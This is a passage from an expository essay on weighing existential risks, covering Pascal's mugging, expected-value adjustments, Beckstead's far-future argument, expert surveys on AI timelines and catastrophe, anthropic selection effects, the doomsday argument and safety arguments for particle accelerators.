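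A huge volcanic eruption shows the practical difference. Nobody knows how to stop one, so a list of natural causes may lead mainly to more research on volcanoes. But the number of deaths would also depend on how many countries rely on imported grain, how much they store, and whether exporters keep selling when harvests fail. Governments can change all of these things before an eruption, and the same changes would help after a nuclear war.

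Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas developed this criticism in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that existential-risk research had concentrated on dramatic hazards and paid too little attention to vulnerability and exposure, so it could miss slower ways for a civilisation to fail. Disaster researchers also had reservations about the older work. A reviewer in *Disaster Prevention and Management* remarked of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that people in the hazards field get used to thinking about the unthinkable, though perhaps not to this extent.

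Causes still matter because they show where prevention can begin. Controls on laboratories might stop someone from releasing a virus, but better grain reserves will not. Reducing vulnerability may also achieve very little against the most extreme hazards, since a large enough asteroid would kill people in strong buildings as well as weak ones.

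## Can vast stakes outweigh small probabilities?

Bostrom's argument for putting extinction first multiplies a very small reduction in risk by a very large number of future lives. A government can justify a grain reserve without such a calculation, by pointing to the people it would feed after a failed harvest. Most people would accept expected-value reasoning like Bostrom's for insurance or a small bet, but when the stakes are enormous, it can imply that someone should give money to an obvious liar who promises a large enough reward.

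### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact way of writing large numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

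Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judged hypotheses by a strict version of Occam's razor. It would write each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its probability for every extra binary digit. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so the threat would be very improbable. But adding one more arrow to the number of victims barely lengthens the program and makes the number vastly larger. The stakes can therefore grow faster than the probability shrinks, and the AI would give absurd threats more weight than the fate of the Earth.

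Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal by magic the next day:

1. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him.
2. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes.
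3. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days.
4. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 happy days, for the price of one.

Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. He has begun to suspect that infinite values caused the problem with his own wager, but everything the mugger offers is finite.

One natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less trust. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noticed that Bostrom's Pascal says this early on and that the mugger never objects. Pascal gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying 100 livres and a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. This protects Pascal only if his trust falls at least as fast as the promises rise. A thief may well not have 20,000 livres, but it is harder to see why someone with real magic powers would be a hundred times less likely to deliver 10¹⁸ happy days than 10¹⁶.

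Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might just as easily kill the people if he gets the money. But they would have to cancel exactly. If people carry out their threats even slightly more often than they do the opposite, the vast number of lives at stake still outweighs the small difference in probability.

Robin Hanson proposed what Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to all the others. The probability that someone has such power should therefore fall in proportion to the number of people affected. This removes the mugger's advantage, but Yudkowsky objected that it could also make someone dismiss a claim that was probable enough to act on. The penalty would also count against Bostrom's own case, since he thought people alive today could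 decide whether 10¹⁶ others ever live.

Yudkowsky had no solution to offer. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay the five dollars.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky also thought nobody should pay, and he explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who treat a rough estimate as though it were the expected value. They admit that their guess about a charity could be badly wrong, but use it unadjusted because, they say, it is as likely to be too low as too high.

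People don't choose restaurants this way. A new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars looks like a worse bet than an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky pointed to BeerAdvocate, a website that added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Under this formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

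Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Amodei to work out a general version. It starts with a "prior", which is what a donor would believe before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

adjusted value = (μ/σ² + x/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

- μ is the average of the prior, the amount of good such an action usually does.
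- σ is the prior's standard deviation, a measure of how widely actions differ.
- x is the estimate for this particular action.
- τ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

The result is an average of μ and x, in which the less uncertain of the two counts for more. Karnofsky set μ at 0 and σ at 1, so an average action scores zero and the formula shrinks to x/(1 + τ²). Here are two invented charities:

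| Charity | Estimate (x) | Error (τ) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well measured | 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Speculative | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The speculative charity looks more than 300 times better at first, but almost worthless once the donor allows for error. Karnofsky thought many people who tried to be cautious adjusted far too little. For example, someone who is 99.99 per cent sure that the estimate of 1,000 is wrong might multiply it by 0.0001 and get 0.1, which is a hundred times the value Karnofsky's formula gives.

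The mugger's claim is like the second charity's, with an error as large as the claim itself. If he promises X, his offer is worth X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so the more he promises, the less Pascal should pay. This result depends on the assumption that the error grows with the promise. If τ stayed at 10, an estimate of 1,000 would be worth 9.9, and a bigger estimate would be worth more. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger who offers no evidence, but less clearly reasonable for a researcher who has studied a danger for years.

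The bell curve also nearly rules out extraordinary opportunities before donors have looked for them. With Karnofsky's numbers, the chance that an action is worth ten or more is below one in 10²³. But Ord had already found that health programmes differ by orders of magnitude.

Karnofsky said the analysis also works with a log-normal distribution, in which the powers of ten follow a bell curve. Suppose projects typically differ by one power of ten, and one project is estimated to be a million (10⁶) times as good as a typical one, but the estimate could easily be wrong by three powers of ten. The formula gives 6 ÷ (1 + 3²), or 0.6, so the donor's middle guess is that the project is 10^0.6, or about four, times as good as a typical one. This is still far below the original estimate, but with the error held fixed, a larger estimate now leads to a higher value.

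Ord replied beneath the post that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards the average. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought neither bell curve suited the mugger or arguments about catastrophic risk. The alternative is a prior with "fat tails", under which extreme values are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve.

Suppose that one project in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. An investigation approves all the good projects and 1 per cent of the worthless ones. An approved project then has about a 1 per cent chance of being good, so it is worth about 10, four times as much as the well-measured charity. If the investigation approves half of the worthless projects, an approved project is worth only about 0.2. Donors with a fat-tailed prior still need good evidence, but they have far more reason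 to look for it, because they might find an extraordinary project. Karnofsky answered that the bell curves suited such cases better than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

He also trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He did not expect donors to calculate with it, since nobody can say precisely how good an average charity is. Instead, he asked for more evidence when someone wanted more from him, and gave extra weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated arguments. Amodei agreed in a comment. He thought maximising expected value might be the right goal but was often a poor working method, and compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

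The Singularity Institute's side also knew about the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) cites Karnofsky's post alongside an article by Muehlhauser on the "optimiser's curse". The curse is that someone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

### Beckstead's defence of the far future

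According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Beckstead had spent a summer as an analyst at GiveWell, directed research at Giving What We Can and just joined FHI. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that what matters most for the world as a whole is how our actions affect the path our descendants follow over millions of years or longer. His claim was about good and bad consequences, and he left open what anyone has a duty to do. He was not highly confident in it but thought it deserved far more attention than it got.

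His calculation starts with the chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years, which he thought it would be overconfident to put below 1 per cent. If humanity did survive that long, he gave it at least a 1 per cent chance of settling space and lasting 100 trillion years. One per cent of 1 per cent of 100 trillion years is 10 billion expected years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries, while making the present century go twice as well would add the value of only one century. Nearly all of this expected future comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years.

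Beckstead needed four assumptions to get from a number of years to an amount of value: that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, that how much value it adds does not depend on how well other periods go, that it counts the same whenever it happens, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

To support the second assumption, he imagined world leaders who decide to build a defence against asteroids for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a distant region of the universe planted life on Earth, and that vast numbers of them had wonderful lives long ago. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that the defence mattered less because the universe had already contained so much good.

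For the third, Beckstead borrowed an example from Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the earlier injury would count as more than a hundred times worse, although both children suffer the same harm. Some economists reply that governments should respect voters' preference for the present. Beckstead answered that this concerns what governments should do once people have decided, whereas he was asking what people should decide. Others say that without discounting we would have to sacrifice far too much for our descendants. He thought we should limit how much morality can demand of us rather than treat later injuries as less bad.

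His practical conclusion was broader than Maxipok. Preventing extinction is one way to change the world's long-term path, but a lasting improvement in values or institutions might also make the whole future a thousandth better, and might be easier to achieve. He called all such lasting shifts "trajectory changes". The United States Constitution is an example, because it could easily have been a different document and it still shapes what the government does. Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly brought the benefits forward, since someone else would have invented it soon afterwards.

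Beckstead distinguished targeted efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as better education, which improve people's ability to deal with whatever happens. Karnofsky and Amodei had already leaned towards broad efforts. In 2011 Amodei wrote that most extreme dangers were too poorly understood for donors to do much about them. He thought the best protection was a politically, economically and socially healthy world.

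Broad efforts are harder to compare, because their value lies mostly in indirect effects. Beckstead suggested, for example, that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. Few members of Giving What We Can would have welcomed this suggestion, and nobody had measured the effects it depends on.

### Fanaticism and cluelessness

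Beckstead's fourth assumption raises the same problem as the mugger. Suppose a donor can secure one good century for humanity with certainty. Someone offers a trade that makes success 1 per cent less likely but a thousand times more valuable. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. If the donor accepts 2,000 of them, the chance of getting anything falls below one in 500 million.

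Beckstead called a donor who keeps accepting these trades "reckless". One who stops somewhere is "timid", because they turn down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other choice is to accept every trade and still prefer the original certainty to the final gamble, which makes the donor's preferences circular. Recklessness also leads to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finitely good one.

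Beckstead found all these options very implausible and had no solution. He recommended relying on the argument for the far future in ordinary cases and generally ignoring far-fetched chances of enormous or infinite value. This advice is sensible but leaves open which chances are far-fetched, so a donor who distrusted the Singularity Institute could put its scenario in that category.

Philosophers have continued the debate. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and supports the request with plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of claims about magic. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks how much it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected-value calculations. LessWrong contributors were still discussing two older remedies in October 2025: a limit on how valuable any outcome can be, and a threshold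 below which people may ignore a probability. The limit makes people timid in Beckstead's sense. The threshold can fail when many people act together, because each of ten million donors might ignore the tiny chance that their own gift matters, even if the project would almost certainly succeed if they all gave.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the far future takes priority under a much wider range of moral and decision-theoretic views than Bostrom or Beckstead used. But in a talk called *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves says the most serious objection is that affecting the very far future may be too difficult.

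A related problem is "cluelessness", which means being unable to tell whether an action's long-term effects will be good or bad overall. Beckstead gave an example in his thesis. He supposed that there was a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war would become a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that this would kill everyone. If faster progress got humanity through the dangerous period a year sooner and so cut the chance of war by a hundredth, it would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. With 10 billion expected years at stake, that is worth 100 years of civilisation. He conceded that someone else might produce an equally rough calculation in which faster progress led to a loss of 100 years.

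Larger stakes don't help with this. If a project might do anything from raising the risk of extinction by one in a million to lowering it by two in a million, Beckstead's figures put its value between a loss of 10,000 years and a gain of 20,000 years. If the future were a thousand times larger, both numbers would be too, but the donor still wouldn't know whether to give. In a shorter version of his case, Beckstead set aside the problem of unreliable probabilities and the long-term effects of ordinary good works, though he said he thought both were more important than the moral question he was answering.

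### One in ten or one in a billion

Many defenders of work on existential risk denied that they were relying on tiny probabilities. In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that people were calling any argument with a large payoff a Pascal's wager, when the wager's flaw is its tiny probability. In 2013 he rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes as a reason to work on existential risk. He thought the world faced several dangers with a substantial chance of deciding its future, so nobody needed to work on one with almost no chance of doing so. Tallinn had told Karnofsky that the chance of an AI disaster was in double digits, and Beckstead noted that some people who had studied existential risk put the total for this century above 10 per cent.

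If these estimates are roughly right, the argument may not need future people. Suppose $1 billion of research would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and count only the seven billion people alive around 2011:

| Risk of extinction | Reduction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | One in 100 | 70 million | about $14 |
| One in a billion | One in ten billion | 0.7 | about $1.4 billion |

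In the first row, the research costs far less per life than malaria nets. Someone who gives $1,000 still has only about one chance in 100 million of making the difference, but their gift is part of a joint effort with a good chance of achieving something. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such causes to voting, where one person is also unlikely to decide the result and nobody considers it a mugging.

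However, the table's figures depend on the research working, which Karnofsky doubted in the Singularity Institute's case even though he took the danger seriously. If the same $1 billion cut a one-in-ten risk by only a millionth of its size, it would save an expected 700 lives at about $1.4 million each. Malaria nets would then be the better choice for anyone who counts only people alive now. Someone who counts the far future could still consider the research a bargain, but they would again be multiplying a very small probability by a very large number.

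A figure of one in ten isn't necessarily reliable either. A donor might start with a higher figure, lower it to one in ten to allow for doubt, and then multiply by the stakes as usual. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues against this method because it treats a shaky probability the same as a well-founded one of equal size.

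## Could the probabilities be estimated?

For most dangers, donors lacked good data on whether the probability was closer to one in ten or one in a billion. Astronomers can track asteroids and date craters, but nobody had comparable records for engineered viruses or superintelligence. Researchers often began by asking people for their best guess.

### Expert surveys

The organisers of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference on catastrophe informally asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

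| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
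| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI is the only risk with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The median estimates for extinction add up to 17.6 per cent, close to the overall estimate of 19 per cent. But that total counts nuclear wars twice and leaves out climate change and totalitarian government, which several participants raised themselves.

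The first column is the easiest to believe, because wars and pandemics have killed millions before and people know roughly how often, while nobody has experience of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and that people tend to give higher probabilities when someone lists the ways a thing could happen. They didn't report how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are probably more worried than most.

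The 19 per cent figure spread anyway. Bostrom quoted it in 2013 but warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general. A later forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, gives four sources for a risk of roughly 5 to 19 per cent by 2100. One is the 2008 survey. Another is the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent a century, to set a discount rate. The other two drew on these, so the four estimates came mostly from one conference poll and one modelling assumption.

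In January 2011 FHI polled participants at another conference, this time about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports 35 replies, from about 41 per cent of participants. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. Individual dates for an even chance ran from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen.

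Respondents to the same questionnaire also estimated the chance that Watson would win *Jeopardy!* the following month. Their median estimate was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. This was the only forecast in the survey that anyone could check quickly, and one match is not enough to judge how good the forecasters were.

The next survey, and the most widely quoted, was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They collected answers in 2012 and 2013 from four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; people who had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's; members of the Greek AI association; and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. The last column of the table is the sum of the average probabilities respondents gave to a bad and to an extremely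 bad long-run outcome.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
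| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the answers and strongly influenced the headline finding that experts saw nearly a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average, while the most-cited authors put it at 8 per cent. Overall, the median respondent gave a 75 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, and a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within two years. The most-cited authors gave 50 and 5 per cent.

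Sceptics may be missing from these figures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied, and three then did. They found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to settle the matter. They also left out anyone who answered "never". When asked for the date of a 90 per cent chance, 28 people gave that answer, and counting them would have moved that median later.

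Respondents also chose the research approaches they thought likely to contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 per cent. Neural networks were chosen by 40 per cent, although most respondents answered after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

Dates from different surveys are hard to compare because each survey defined the goal differently. In 2011 FHI asked about machines that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which sounds easier, and their median date for an even chance was ten years earlier. In 2009 Seth Baum and two colleagues asked 21 people at an AGI conference about several milestones. The median dates for an even chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam,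 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The choice of respondents mattered at least as much. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 123 people answered a question about the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never". "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, but the gap between those answers and 2040 is too large for wording alone to explain.

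The overall median date for a 10 per cent chance of a machine that could do most professions was 2022. No such machine existed by then, but this is hardly evidence against the respondents, who had thought that the likely result. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge opinion, not offer well-founded predictions, and their survey is useful for that. It shows that many people in AI, including well-known ones who had no connection with the Singularity Institute, thought human-level machines quite likely within their children's lifetimes, though it doesn't show that they were in a position to know.

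### Past predictions of AI

One way to find out is to see how earlier forecasters did. Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34 per cent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39 per cent of the other 33.

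That distance is convenient for a forecaster because it is short enough to make the work seem important and long enough that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that AI experts expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

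Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that expert predictions resembled both non-expert predictions and 15 predictions that had already failed. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) found that the comparison with non-experts was mistaken, because the data did not identify which predictors were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups, which made similar results unsurprising. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

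Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. According to the new figures in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54 per cent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Predictions still clustered after the correction, at least among enthusiasts, but the figures no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference.

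The comparison with failed predictions has another weakness. It includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, so it would leave out a forecast made in 1970 for the year 2100. People who publish a date unprompted may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated the time to adult human-level AI. Only 1 per cent chose ten years and 17 per cent chose twenty, while 25 per cent chose more than fifty. The database seems to have counted the whole poll as one prediction.

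There is a stronger reason for doubt, independent of the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of predictable work, from progress that needs a new insight. A manager can reasonably guess when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely say when they will settle the Riemann hypothesis. The steady growth of computing power was mostly grind, and forecasters predicted it well. Many then assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's speed, without showing that it needed no new insights.

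AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that when predictions of when AI will arrive are spread over a century or so, many of them must be wrong, but the whole range may still be informative. A donor could sensibly conclude that AI might come in 20 years or in 100, and should distrust anyone who was sure of either.

### What survivors cannot see

For natural dangers there is at least a long record, since life on Earth has lasted almost four billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this record does not show that disasters able to end all life are very rare, because only survivors can look back, a bias called an observation selection effect. Bostrom had made the same point in 2002.

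Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be for an event such as a giant volcanic eruption. They supposed that it has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and that intelligent life survives it one time in ten. On 1,000 such planets:

1. The eruption happens on 500 planets and misses the other 500.
2. Life survives on 50 of the planets where it happens.
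3. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past.

An observer who took 9 per cent as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the chance of surviving the disaster falls. If nobody could survive it, every observer would find no trace of past disasters, however dangerous their planet was. The paper argued that the effect matters for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars when scientists estimate the danger mainly from traces on Earth. Tracking the asteroids themselves avoids most of the problem because it doesn't rely on Earth's own history.

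Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that survival is evidence. Imagine 1,000 safe planets, each with a 10 per cent chance of the eruption, and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with a 50 per cent chance. Life again survives one eruption in ten.

| What observers find in their past | Safe planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| An eruption that life survived | 10 | 50 |
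| No observers left | 90 | 450 |

Someone who finds no eruption should put the odds at 900 to 500 that their planet is safe. They would reach the same odds if eruptions never killed anyone. Likewise, the odds for someone who does find an eruption don't depend on whether eruptions kill. Disasters on dangerous planets are less likely to be observed, but those planets also have fewer observers, and the two effects cancel. The bias returns only if people don't treat their own existence as evidence about which kind of planet they are on.

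*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose two levels of nuclear danger seemed equally likely beforehand, one giving humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving and the other a 90 per cent chance. Humanity's survival makes the lower level 90 times as likely as the higher. This fits common sense, since someone who has survived many rounds of Russian roulette has some reason to think the gun was not loaded.

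Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the risk of cosmic disasters in a way that avoided the bias. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many habitable planets. If something regularly sterilised whole regions of space, most observers should be on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Natural particle collisions of the relevant kind seemed at least a thousand times more frequent than those in accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth below one in a trillion a year.

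The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that an asteroid or a supernova cannot sterilise a planet that does not exist yet. If disasters strike only after planets form, Earth's late formation is no evidence of how common they are. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works better for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would also stop new planets from forming. In their extended paper, they rely on the formation date mainly for that case, and they thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes in the first version.

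Kent also denied that an annual risk of one in a trillion is obviously small enough. That risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year among the people then alive, or 10,000 expected lives lost a year using the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's later calculation.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter took reasoning about observers much further, and John Leslie developed his idea into an argument about human extinction. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of that total, your chance of being among the first 200 billion is 100 per cent in the first case and one in 1,000 in the second. Therefore, even without learning anything about specific dangers such as viruses or bombs, someone who started with a 5 per cent credence in the smaller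 total should raise it to about 98 per cent.

The usual objection is that you were also more likely to exist at all if more people ever live. The larger total is 1,000 times the smaller one, so it should get 1,000 times as much weight before you consider when you were born. This exactly cancels the doomsday effect and brings the probability back to 5 per cent.

The objection also has an awkward consequence. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* discusses a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which a "presumptuous philosopher" uses the same rule to tell physicists that the universe must be the one with more observers, so they need no experiment. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects the objection and derives an annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent. *How to Select Observers* (2020) instead disputes the starting point, arguing that people are born into a world, not picked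 at random from everyone who will ever live.

An annual risk of 0.2 per cent comes to about 18 per cent over a century, close to the 2008 survey's 19 per cent, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The doomsday argument is worth studying as a puzzle about evidence, but it is a poor guide for donors. Its estimate ranges from 5 to 98 per cent depending on an assumption that no observation can test, and it doesn't help them choose which danger to work on.

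### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists could calculate the danger from a particle accelerator in much more detail. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, spoke at the 2008 Oxford conference of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰.

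Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

- X means that the catastrophe happens.
- A means that the argument is sound.
- P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the safety report.
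- P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

For the LHC, take Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ as the first figure. Ord and colleagues were willing to suppose, generously, that only one argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in 1,000, then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.9999 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is one in ten million, which means an expected 650 deaths with 6.5 billion people alive. Mangano's figure contributes practically nothing to this risk, and the result would be the same if the safety report had given 10⁻²⁰.

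Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. An earlier accelerator on Long Island had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case did not account for the selection effect. Kent's objections to the argument they proposed in its place are further evidence that such flaws are not rare.

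The weakness of the method is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Keeping the chance of a flaw at one in 10,000, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | One in a million | 6,500 |
| One in 1,000 | One in 10 million | 650 |
| One in a million | One in 10 billion | 0.65 |

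Ord and colleagues calculated that the chance would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths under 1,000, and thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a mistake in a safety report does not by itself make a planet-destroying black hole plausible. The formula shows that one argument cannot justify a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but it does not provide the correct figure.

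A safety case is stronger when it rests on more than one argument. In their study, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued first that tiny black holes would evaporate. They then argued that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so astronomers' evidence from cosmic rays would apply. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If two fully independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would fail only one time in a million. Arguments that share the same physics give less protection.

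Ord and colleagues argued that the formula does not forbid acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no proof of their safety can be perfect, because without any known mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They also applied the method to their own argument. In their example, a report estimated a risk of one in a billion, and the corrected figure was one in a million. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong, the report's estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

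The formula changes estimates of AI risk less, because hardly anyone who worried about AI started from one in a billion. Doubt about an argument barely moves an estimate of 10 per cent, though it does lower estimates close to certainty. If someone is 99.99 per cent sure of disaster, but admits a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed and would put the risk at 20 per cent if it were, their estimate should fall to about 96 per cent.

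### Deciding with rough numbers

People who refuse to use poor estimates still have to make a decision, because doing nothing is one of the options, so they have to work with imprecise and disputed judgements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without any large statistical trials to draw on.

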